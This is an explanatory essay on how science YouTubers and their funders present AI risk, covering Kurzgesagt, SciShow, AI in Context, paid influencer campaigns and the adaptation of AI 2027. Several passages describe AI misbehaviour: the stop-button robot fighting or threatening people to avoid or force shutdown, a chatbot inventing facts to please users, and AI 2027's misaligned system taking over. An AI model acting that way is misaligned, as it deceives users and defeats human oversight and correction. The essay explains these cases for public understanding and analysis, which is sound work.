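In 2026 YouTube's automatic detector mistook a human-made Kurzgesagt video about microscopic superpredators for AI-generated slop and penalised it. *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop* (Kotzer, 2026) reported in August that the video had some of the worst numbers in the channel's history, and that YouTube confirmed the mistake after the studio contacted it. *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation* (Kottke, 2026), from December, presents the studio's video response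 to people who use AI to make lookalikes of its work. Kurzgesagt calls the copies "literal garbage", but the quoted passage is mainly about how beginners learn. It argues that they can recognise good work before they can make it, that they improve by working through this frustrating gap, and that someone who gets a passable picture from a machine may never do so.

None of this involves losing control of AI. People deliberately use AI to make slop, usually for money, and the tools mostly do what these people want. YouTube's detector made a serious mistake, but employees could find out what had happened and correct it.

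The two concerns can lead a viewer to opposite conclusions. In the slop video, Kurzgesagt calls current AI "a very complex hammer" and says that "there is nobody home". The case for extinction risk concerns future capabilities and doesn't depend on consciousness, but a viewer could easily conclude that a machine this unreliable will never threaten anyone. The video also contains a small example of the alignment problem. Kurzgesagt explains that the AI made up facts about brown dwarfs "to fulfil its goal, to make us happy". Its developers wanted accurate answers, but it had learned to give pleasing ones. The studio could have used this example to supply the step missing from its 2024 video.

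### Computerphile, Veritasium, Hank Green and the BBC

Computerphile supplied that step years earlier. It films computer scientists, many of them from the University of Nottingham, where Miles was a PhD student, and a cameraman asks the questions a layperson would ask. In a 2017 video about the "stop button" problem, Miles imagines a robot that wants to make a cup of tea. A baby is in its way, so its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot fights the owner off because it can't make tea once it is switched off. Miles then explains, in terms anyone can follow, why two sensible-sounding fixes fail. If the designers make being switched off exactly as rewarding as making tea, the robot immediately hits the switch itself, since that is easier. If only a human can reach the switch, the robot has a reason to frighten the human into pressing it.

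Computerphile presents AI risk as ordinary computer science, alongside videos on encryption and sorting algorithms. It also features researchers with other views, so it doesn't look like a campaign. In 2024 another Nottingham researcher, Mike Pound, discussed evidence that models might need impractical amounts of data to keep improving, and asked whether generative AI had already peaked. Generative AI kept improving over the next two years.

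Veritasium also has a broad audience, but a prominent video it made about AI focused on the benefits. Series Reminder's *Veritasium* lists *The Most Useful Thing AI Has Ever Done*, a February 2025 video about predicting the shapes of proteins, in a catalogue of about 400. The same technology could cure diseases and still become dangerous, so the video isn't an argument against AI risk, but subscribers who saw only this one saw AI presented as a scientific instrument.

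Hank Green, a science presenter and novelist, has covered the subject by interviewing people who disagree. Besides a sponsored episode of his channel SciShow, he has published unpaid interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with one of the two men who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes all these views seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he is a very optimistic person. His doubts may be an advantage with viewers who share them, because they can listen to a frightening guest without feeling that the host is trying to recruit them. A campaigner might still see those doubts as a weakness, and viewers may also decide that they can stay calm because Green heard the whole argument and did.

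Complexly, the company Green founded with his brother John, also makes the educational channel Crash Course. Its episode *How could AI transform society?*, the second in a series on the futures of AI, presents a choice between booming economies with plenty of free time and "something a lot darker". A series has more room than a single episode to return to the question. On the episode's page, Crash Course also assures viewers that people made it without AI, much as Kurzgesagt does.

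The BBC World Service took the opposite approach to production, using generative AI tools to recreate scenes from the AI 2027 scenario in a 2025 video that also included experts' opinions of the forecast. Viewers trust a public broadcaster differently from a favourite YouTuber. They expect it to report a dramatic prediction as news and ask who disputes it, so the BBC could tell the story without endorsing it. For people who had seen AI 2027 only as a viral video, the BBC's coverage signalled that the scenario was more than an internet rumour.

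### Presenters who doubt it

Some creators have responded to these videos. One YouTube critic, whose targets include Kurzgesagt's 2024 film, argues that giving current systems more computing power won't produce AGI and that talk of doom distracts from real problems with AI. The physicist Angela Collier expressed similar doubts in the title of a 2023 video, *AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway*. On this view, the software isn't intelligent, but people will still do plenty of damage with it.

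The technical objection has become harder to defend as models have improved, and it was never quite an argument against the risk. The critic cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has said the field is moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. But Sutskever now runs a company set up to build superintelligence. He thinks this will take new ideas, not that it won't happen. Kurzgesagt deserved the criticism for saying that AI could be made more powerful "simply" by adding computers and money, but its conclusion could still hold without that claim.

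The objection about distraction is stronger, because it still applies as AI models improve. If a channel makes one AI video a year, an episode about extinction takes the place of one about fraud, surveillance or jobs. But the complaint hardly fits Kurzgesagt. Three of the four AI videos described here, from 2017, 2025 and 2026, were about harm to workers, public knowledge or artists.

### One episode among hundreds

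Specialist channels struggle most with getting uninterested people to start watching, and a trusted host solves that problem. Kurzgesagt's subscribers know the narrator and the cartoon birds, and they have learned that a video will probably be good even if its subject sounds unpromising. They extend some of that confidence to what the narrator says about superintelligence.

Viewers' confidence in these channels comes from videos on other subjects. A viewer who has found Kurzgesagt reliable on vaccines has no particular reason to rely on its account of AGI, where there is less evidence and the studio has less to check its claims against. The narrator sounds equally sure on both subjects. The phrase "This is all speculative" takes about two seconds of a 17-minute film, and the animation around it is as polished as in the channel's videos on settled biology.

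A single episode also has to cover the whole subject. Miles can spend one video on the off switch and another on a different objection because his viewers come back for the same subject, whereas Kurzgesagt's next video may be about ants. Its 2024 film gives viewers nothing to do about AI, except perhaps take a course in how chatbots work, and anyone it worried would have to open the source sheet or search for more. The four AI videos are about 1% of the English channel's output, so even a loyal subscriber could easily have missed the only one about losing control.

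## Who pays for the videos

Kurzgesagt's film about superintelligence ended with an advertisement for online lessons, but Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a direct interest in the subject, has also sponsored the studio. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has put millions of dollars into educational videos. Other makers live on donations, advertising or a salary, and some campaign groups now pay established presenters directly. Some of these arrangements give payers much more control than others, and some push makers toward viewers who already agree with them.

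### Grants and contracts

Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* describes a contract worth €2,413,800 (then $2,649,936) over two years to make videos on topics relevant to effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, and to translate existing videos into other languages. Open Philanthropy lists the project among its grants but used a contractor agreement. Unlike a grant, which usually supports work the recipient wants to do anyway, a contract buys something the payer wants.

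Kurzgesagt says this sponsor had no influence on the 2024 film. That could be true of the whole script even if the contract affected which subjects the studio chose. Still, about €1.2 million a year probably isn't most of the income of a studio that now has almost 70 full-time staff, so Kurzgesagt could probably afford to lose it.

Rational Animations would find it much harder to do without Open Philanthropy, which has supported it three times since 2021. The exact total is unclear because two public pages give different sums for the 2024 grant. In April 2025, *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, listed the grant at €1,370,000, with a note that the amount had changed that January. By October 2025, Open Philanthropy listed it at €2,740,000, twice as much.

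| Award | Total using Good Ventures' 2024 figure | Total using Open Philanthropy's 2024 figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (two grants) | $285,000 | $285,000 |
| May 2023 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| February 2024 | $1,495,355 | $2,980,355 |
| All awards | $2,780,355 | $4,265,355 |

The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy doubled the grant. The two dollar amounts for 2024 differ by exactly $1,485,000. This is slightly less than the first €1,370,000 was worth, as expected if the funder added the same amount in euros later at a different exchange rate. The channel reports a total of $4,395,132. That is about $130,000 more than the higher total in the table, which exchange rates or a small extra grant could explain, but $1.6 million more than the lower one.

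All these grants paid for animating videos about AI and AI risk, along with rationality, effective altruism and "transformative technology". Open Philanthropy's purpose was closer to recruitment than to informing the public. For the first round, it invited applications from outreach projects that would grow the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks, and it categorized its 2023 support the same way.

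Miles has received much less. He paid for his early videos himself, began asking for grants in about 2018 and got roughly $40,000 for a year's work. Abramovitch and Austin estimated his total at about $1 million, which he thought couldn't be right. He puts it near $300,000, but he hasn't kept careful records and got that number by asking an AI research tool. He had expected it to be higher and now thinks he should have been spending more.

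### Viewers, advertisers and employers

Donations from viewers come with the fewest conditions. Miles's paying supporters got places on his Discord server, but none of them could commission a script. But people who pay for videos about AI risk mostly agree with them already, so a maker who depends on these donations has a reason to produce what supporters enjoy, which may not persuade a stranger.

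A company that advertises online lessons in a video has little reason to mind what the video says about superintelligence, provided that enough people watch and nothing in it embarrasses the company. The maker earns more by reaching more people, whatever they believe. But advertising is an uncertain income for a channel that publishes two or three videos a year, and it rewards a frightening title as much as a good explanation. Kurzgesagt can also sell posters and "survival kits" to its millions of subscribers, which a small specialist channel can't do.

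An employer has the most control, since it can choose the subject, approve the script and decide whether to publish. 80,000 Hours employs the team behind AI in Context. Its *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) introduces the third video by crediting Yudkowsky and Soares with doing more than almost anyone to make AI safety a recognised field. Viewers would be unlikely to mistake this for a neutral organisation's view. The arrangement is at least easy to understand, because the charity puts its name on the work. The team was also free to disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the video.

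Research and campaign groups also hire people to spread their message through other people's channels. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) (roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI?"), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes a social media job that the Center for AI Safety advertised in June 2026 with a salary of $120,000 to $160,000. The person hired would turn research into posts, join discussions in comment sections, and recruit creators and people who cut long videos into clips. The advertisement described this work as building "the amplifier network". When such work succeeds, viewers may see several familiar creators make the same point in the same week without knowing that it was one person's job to arrange it.

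### Recruiting creators

The Future of Life Institute's accelerator pays creators who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and that its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year. If the 30 projects used about a year's budget, they received about $40,000 each on average, but the institute may have spent more slowly at first.

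Applicants propose their own ideas, but the Future of Life Institute suggests some examples, such as a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter about safety research, or a short series on jobs by a channel that normally covers education. It especially wants creators who will keep returning to the subject. In September 2026 it began to give priority to three topics: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, harmful incidents involving advanced AI, and how people might lose control of it. The institute therefore steers the choice of subject. On its page, it also accuses AI companies of racing "recklessly", so a creator who thinks these companies are behaving sensibly probably wouldn't apply.

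The institute requires everyone it funds to disclose the support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". A spoken sentence at the start of a video might qualify, and so might a line at the bottom of its description, though far fewer viewers would notice the line in the description.

In May 2026 the institute also published a $250,000 grant for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which aims to interest storytellers in covering AI safety in mass media.

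Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen founded the Frame Fellowship, which trains people and introduces them to possible funders. Its first programme lasted eight weeks and had more than 150 applicants. Those it accepted got money, studio space and advice from Miles, Drew Spartz, the AI in Context team and others. Singh lists ControlAI among Frame's partners, along with the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. Mox, another partner, had planned a bigger programme, a paid three-month fellowship for 20 creators.

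In return, the fellows had to devote 60% of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society. They could meet the quota with videos about automation at work and never mention extinction. They could presumably also have argued that the risks were exaggerated, though that would have taken some courage after two months among people who fear a catastrophe.

Singh's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the fellows made over 260 pieces of content, with more than 7 million estimated views. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows got funding, contracts or partnerships from organisations including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Seismic. Singh sees this as a sign of success, and for the fellows it surely was. It also means that a creator can learn the subject from a group of organisations and then depend on that group for work. A creator who hopes for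 another contract may make videos that suit these organisations without being told what to say.

The second programme was scheduled for ten weeks, from September 7 to November 15, 2026. *Meet the Fellows* lists a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist who has worked with The New York Times, and a co-founder of a studio with a million subscribers. They know how to hold the attention of people who didn't come for AI. Six of the 14 fellows planned to work with a particular organisation during the programme. One was to help MATS, a research training programme, attract more applicants, and another was to translate the Center for AI Safety's research for a mass audience. Singh had proposed this arrangement after the first programme, as an "Amplifier" track that would place fellows inside safety organisations to spread their messages. It may make the videos more accurate, because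 fellows can easily consult the researchers, but it also makes their job closer to public relations than to journalism.

### ControlAI and the SciShow episode

In 2025, ControlAI paid for a SciShow episode hosted by Hank Green, *We've Lost Control of AI*, which got well over a million views. Neither The Philadelphia Inquirer nor the episode's critics report how much ControlAI paid.

ControlAI's involvement was public. Green recommended the group at the end, and the video's description encouraged viewers to sign up for its tools for political action. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an essay on fromjason.xyz, objects that this was not a normal sponsorship. It argues that a channel normally makes the video it wants to make and puts an advertisement in the middle, as when a technology reviewer talks about iPads and then promotes a screen protector, but that here "The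 video itself is the advertisement." The distinction is fair, because Kurzgesagt's viewers could skip the part about online lessons and miss nothing about AI, while SciShow's viewers couldn't separate the sponsor's cause from the lesson.

The critics' most specific complaint is that Green read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 almost word for word but left out "extinction", as did the description. The essay considers several motives, including a wish to spare viewers anxiety, a wish to worry them just enough to click on the link, and embarrassment, but there is no good evidence for any of them. Viewers heard a milder claim than the one the signatories had endorsed, and someone who would have laughed at the original might have accepted it.

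The sponsor, ControlAI, stated its opinion openly elsewhere. *Superintelligent AI*, the group's home page, says in its headline that AI poses "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The omission was a serious lapse for an educational channel, whose viewers expect it to quote its sources accurately. But it made the episode less frightening, which doesn't fit well with the view that ControlAI paid Green to spread panic.

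Green cited the right document, though the essay also claims that the Nobel laureates had instead signed a different appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Geoffrey Hinton was among more than 350 people who signed the 2023 statement, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed it, and both men won Nobel Prizes the following year.

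Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, made a video called *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. He argues that the SciShow episode wrongly compared AI development to the Manhattan Project, and makes the familiar objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. ControlAI had once approached him about working together, and after looking into the group he came to feel it was acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry. *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI* raises similar concerns about SciShow, Kurzgesagt and the science presenter Kyle Hill.

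The worry behind this is regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that protect them from competitors. If governments allowed only licensed firms to build powerful AI, the largest companies could afford the licence, but makers of free, open models might not survive. According to fromjason.xyz, ControlAI lobbies for such licences. On its home page, however, ControlAI asks governments to prohibit superintelligence altogether. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, so ControlAI is unlikely to be a propaganda arm for the industry.

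Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted to help his viewers understand an increasingly powerful technology by showing them a variety of views, and pointed to the unsponsored interviews on his personal channel. The interviews are a reasonable defence of his work as a whole, but people who watch only SciShow saw the sponsored episode and not the interviews. In the parts of his statement that the newspaper printed, Green doesn't mention the missing word or explain how much ControlAI had to do with the script.

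### Hossenfelder's offer

On September 5, 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about an offer she had turned down. According to Huxiu's account of the video, a lobbying agency offered her a large fee to promote the idea that AI was about to destroy humanity, but wouldn't name its client. The script was ready, including the papers to cite and the warnings to repeat, and she would have had little say even in how afraid she looked on camera. She also said that people pay creators to claim AI will make everything better, and that creators don't disclose most of these deals.

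If her account is accurate, this was far worse than the SciShow arrangement, because Hossenfelder herself would not have known whose words she was reading, whereas Green's viewers knew which group stood to benefit. But Huxiu's version doesn't name the agency or the client, so no organisation has a specific accusation to answer. It also doesn't give the fee or quote any of the script. One offer can't show how common such deals are, though a presenter who gets many offers may know better than most people.

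The offer sounds closer to Protect What's Human, a campaign for stricter AI regulation that the Future of Life Institute pays for, than to the institute's accelerator, which asks creators for their own ideas and requires disclosure. The institute announced the campaign in February 2026 with a first budget of up to $8 million, more than six years of the accelerator's planned spending. The campaign concentrated on Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with $1.2 million for television, streaming and social media advertising in North Carolina alone.

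Huxiu reports that the public relations firm People First recruited creators for the campaign. It looked for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, regardless of how few followers they had. The creators made a video within a common framework, revised it, posted it and were paid 10 to 15 working days later. Huxiu's account doesn't connect this campaign with the offer to Hossenfelder, and the institute announced the campaign publicly, unlike the anonymous client. But someone who saw a local teacher's post with no sponsor named could easily have taken it for a spontaneous opinion.

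### Paid creators on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation have also paid creators, and were less open about it in the documented cases. Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums). WIRED found that a marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's AI. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) quotes a suggested script in which the speaker has "just learned" that China might get personal data "from me and my kids", and ends by declaring support for "Team USA".

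The agency looked for women who posted about family and everyday life and had left-leaning audiences. One of them, Uche Madson, told 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important. She and another influencer labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser. Followers could tell that somebody had paid for the posts, but would probably have guessed an app or gadget maker rather than a political group that supports the AI industry.

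The evidence doesn't fully support the headline from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. Huxiu reports that OpenAI told WIRED it had no organisational connection with the super PAC Leading the Future and had given it no company money. The money came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Palantir's connection is also through an individual, its co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is another backer. Leading the Future has reported more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, over 17 times the first budget of Protect What's Human. However, super PACs normally spend most of their money on election campaigns, and how much Leading the Future spends on influencers isn't known.

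A larger operation came to light in November 2026, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles about AI. Most of the articles took the industry's side. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, noticed that the influencers' shortened links passed through the same intermediate web address, which carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, before reaching the article. Some of the final links also named Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for each click or sign-up. Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Several defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Most of the posts gave no indication of payment. Urban Legend declined to comment.

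The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't show who its clients were. Only one post named Build American AI as the advertiser. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that was due to host one of the Frame fellows, so it has a stake in this dispute. But it also reports that three of the promoted articles called for caution about AI, which doesn't help its side. Hossenfelder was apparently right that both messages have undisclosed buyers, though in this network the industry's side bought far more.

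AI companies also pay creators to promote their products. *Chatbot Doomerism* (2026), a polemic about the companies' plans to sell shares to the public, claims that many people who post excitedly about AI are "being paid very well for it", and mentions Microsoft and Google. This is ordinary marketing as long as the creator discloses it. It may still affect what people believe about risk, because viewers who see a favourite presenter cheerfully use a chatbot every week get a strong impression that the technology is harmless, without hearing any argument.

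### Did funders manufacture the fear?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump on AI, argued in November 2025 that Americans distrust AI because rich donors have paid for propaganda. He called the donors and the groups they support the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the argument to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt says that a few people connected with effective altruism, including Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have given more than $1 billion to this work. She concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

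She is right that much of the money comes from very few people. One grantmaker has given Rational Animations millions, and the same few organisations are both Frame's partners and later clients of its fellows. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the groups are "more fragmented and less sinister" than this suggests, and that they can share a vocabulary without coordinating. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants people to enjoy the technology's benefits.

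But the billion dollars is a poor measure of propaganda, because it covers all efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research at universities and AI companies. The sums for Kurzgesagt, Rational Animations and Miles, a year of the accelerator, the storytelling grant and the whole $8 million campaign add up to about $17 million, less than 2% of the billion. That leaves out ControlAI's fees, the budgets of 80,000 Hours and Frame, and much else, and not all of the Kurzgesagt money was for videos about AI. But even several times as much would be a small part of the billion, and most of the campaign money arrived after Sacks made his accusation.

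Sacks's main evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. That gap is very weak evidence about the effect of a few American donors, because the two countries differ in many other ways, from economic growth to press freedom. Sacks was also not a neutral observer. He has since started an AI super PAC, and Model Republic found connections between some of the Urban Legend campaigns and a political group linked to him.

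Adelstein made a better argument against the charge. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers these donors talk about. Seismic's research supports him, finding that the public ranked existential risk below other concerns about AI. If the donors set out to make the country afraid of extinction, they have had little success.

This argument is weaker for 2026 than for 2025, because some funders have begun to campaign on the more common worries. Advertisements for Protect What's Human showed farmers, carpenters and children on bicycles, and hardly any technology. The campaign also quoted Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Garcia had sued the companies involved and spoken in Congress. Her grief was real, but the institute, whose main concern is a different danger, chose to put advertising money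 behind a campaign built on such worries. Funders like this one can amplify existing public anger about AI and direct it toward the laws they want.

Another version of the charge is that fear of AI helps AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and the industry's super PACs accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour the company. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about this, Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Tallinn didn't reply. Anthropic has said that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

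Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that experts without ties to AI companies are just as worried about AI as the companies are. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he has a side in the argument, but these facts are hard to explain if the fear began as marketing, though a company could still profit from a fear it sincerely holds.

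Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project, also denies that safety advocates raise the alarm in order to help AI companies. He worries that many people in the movement are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would seriously harm them. A funder with that problem would pay for videos that describe the danger accurately but ask viewers for something the companies can easily accept.

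## How research becomes a script, and what is lost

A sponsor can choose a video's subject, but what viewers learn depends on many smaller decisions by writers, advisers and editors. They have to turn a forecast with several appendices, or a paper full of test conditions, into something a stranger will watch for half an hour. A script can get nearly every fact right and still leave viewers believing something its source doesn't support, usually because the writers left out an important detail or mentioned it too late.

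### From a topic to a finished video

AI in Context took about nine weeks to make its AI 2027 video and about eleven to make the one on MechaHitler. The team keeps a running list of dozens of possible topics and looks for stories it can use to explain a technical point. For the most promising, it drafts titles, an opening and the main events, along with arguments for and against making the video. This stage took up to three weeks for MechaHitler and hardly any time for AI 2027, which already had a plot.

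That plot was already gripping before AI in Context worked on it, partly because a professional writer, Scott Alexander, had revised it. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, the scenario's co-author Eli Lifland explains that the project took more than a year. Alexander spent much less time on it than the others, but he rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

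Scripting takes three or four weeks and limits how many videos the team can make. Colleagues at 80,000 Hours, outside volunteers and technical advisers all comment on the drafts. The team was still writing the first two scripts at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voiceover. The main shoot lasts about three days, in a rented studio with a hired crew, and the team often records interviews separately by video call. Editing and launch preparations take about another month. One round of notes can contain more than 200 comments, from "this cut feels fast" to a suggestion to reshoot something. Technical advisers sign off before release.

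For the third video the team allowed much more time for writing, and 80,000 Hours thanked Steven Adler and Alex Lawsen for technical advice. Advisers like these are good at catching errors but less likely to notice missing caveats, because they already know them and can supply them without thinking. The credits reproduced in Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* give special thanks to Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027. They could correct any mistake about their scenario, but they were badly placed to judge how much a newcomer should trust it.

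When the team announced the MechaHitler video in 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, it acknowledged leaving out "a million points and counterarguments" that it could have included. It also listed hopes it hadn't yet tested, including that viewers wouldn't mind that it had trimmed the story.

### The robot and the stop button

Rob Miles's stop-button video for Computerphile uses a thought experiment and needs no forecast or laboratory result. A robot wants to make tea, a baby is in its path, and its owner reaches for the off switch. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot scores 100 for making tea and 0 if someone switches it off, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. If it has a 95% chance of succeeding, carrying on is worth 95 points, while letting its owner reach the switch is worth 0. So the robot fights its owner off, even though it doesn't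 fear death or dislike the baby. Neither the baby nor the owner's wishes affect its score.

With the same numbers, the two obvious fixes fail. If being off also scores 100, the robot switches itself off at once, because that guarantees 100 points while making the tea has an expected score of 95. If only a person can reach the switch, being off still scores higher, so the robot has a reason to threaten the baby, which would probably get someone to press the switch.

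Choosing a different number doesn't solve the problem. If being off is worth 90, the robot loses five points whenever someone stops it, so it resists. At exactly 95 it is indifferent, but only until something changes its chances of making tea. If a cup broke, being switched off would score higher than carrying on, and if the kettle turned out to be full, the robot would resist again. The designers could try to hide the switch, but a robot that can find its way around a house and learn from what it sees might well discover it.

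This is good teaching because newcomers are likely to think of the same repairs and can see why each one fails. Researchers call the general idea behind the robot's resistance instrumental convergence. Very different goals can give a system the same reason to stay switched on, since it can't achieve any of them if it is switched off.

The robot resists, though, because the argument assumes it compares all its options by a fixed score and nothing else. Companies don't write a score like this for a chatbot, and a thought experiment can't show how often training produces a system that behaves as if it had one. Miles doesn't need to give a probability, because he is presenting a puzzle for designers. But a viewer who remembers the fight and forgets the assumption will mistake the puzzle for a prediction.

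### Retelling AI 2027

AI in Context based its first video on *AI 2027*, a scenario made up almost entirely of predictions. Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, a machine transcript of the video, shows how closely the script follows the scenario. The script includes the stolen model, the leaked memo, the committee's vote and both endings. It also keeps many of the numbers, such as 200,000 copies of Agent-3 that do the work of 50,000 top engineers at 30 times human speed. The presenter, Aric Floyd, makes clear that humanity survives in the slowdown ending partly through luck. This matches the scenario, whose authors tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on luck but, Lifland says, couldn't make one seem realistic.

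The video adds a lot of its own material. Floyd uses blocks to represent the computing power behind each model and runs out of them. The script compares Agent-2, which is loyal but tends to flatter, with the heroine of the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*. Before the vote, Floyd asks viewers to pause and decide what they would do if they were on the committee. Four sidebars, totaling just under five minutes, explain ideas such as feedback loops and how a system can end up with goals that nobody chose.

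The video changes how people die, which makes the story less lurid. In the written scenario, the joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the video, it "doesn't go out of its way to wipe out humanity" but keeps building until people are in the way, and Floyd compares their fate to that of chimpanzees cleared to make room for Kinshasa. The change fits the wider argument, which doesn't depend on malice, but it gives a sceptical viewer no definite mechanism to question.

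The script mainly loses the authors' uncertainty. Near the start, Floyd tells viewers that the report "predicts the extinction of the human race unless we make different choices". Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because it could keep people alive using very few resources, and he recalls that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He puts the chance of AIs developing the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. The authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

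Floyd does say that events are very unlikely to unfold exactly as the authors describe, that the scenario "is not prophecy", and that he doesn't want to accept it uncritically. Several experts then disagree with parts of it. One calls the ease of alignment in the good ending a fantasy, and another expects AGI to take at least a decade and probably much longer. The video's description links to a post about Kokotajlo's median forecast, which had moved to 2028.

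But the part with the experts begins 26 and a half minutes into the video, and by late 2025 people had watched an average of about nine and a half minutes per view. At that point, the video is still describing how Chinese spies steal the model. Unless many viewers skipped ahead, no more than about 36% of views can have reached the experts, and the true share is probably well below that. A sentence about uncertainty in the introduction would have reached far more people than two and a half minutes of disagreement near the end.

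A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that even viewers who finished the video would miss the most important caveats. The commenter argued that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, and critics had found that the headline date came largely from choices built into the model, regardless of the data put into it. The model also relied on a graph by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The graph shows the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, and some researchers considered it a poor basis for predictions.

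Lifland's account supports much of this. He says the detailed forecasts of when AI would arrive and how fast it would then improve came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team therefore used those forecasts mostly to explain its reasoning, not to set the date. He also concedes that critics found real problems in the timelines model, though he thinks the best-known critique was too dismissive of scenario-writing in general. A viewer who hears Floyd call the report "thoroughly researched" would probably assume the date came from a calculation.

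The same commenter objected to how the video presents expert opinion. After the interviews, Floyd says that none of these experts doubts that "a wild future" is coming, and that they disagree only about when. That may be true of the people he interviewed, but AI in Context chose them. Floyd also says it is starting to look as if no fundamental challenge remains. Viewers should have heard that in a 2025 survey by a leading association of AI researchers, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI.

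### How the forecasts fared

Events since then have weakened one part of this objection. The scenario looked too fast in February 2026, when *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from AI Futures Project, put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although company revenue was slightly ahead of it. AI Futures Project also admitted that a graph in the original forecast contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle had grown at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that matched the scenario's dates.

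The review also found a possible error in the scenario, which had predicted no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted or threatened users unprompted. The MechaHitler incident, the subject of AI in Context's second video, happened in 2025, though users had provoked some of the chatbot's behaviour.

The authors' own forecasts moved back and forth. FutureSearch, a more cautious group of forecasters who had studied the scenario's models, found that the authors drifted toward FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland returned to earlier dates in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

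Most other forecasters did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI researchers had all expected slower progress. In December 2024, the median estimate among over 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

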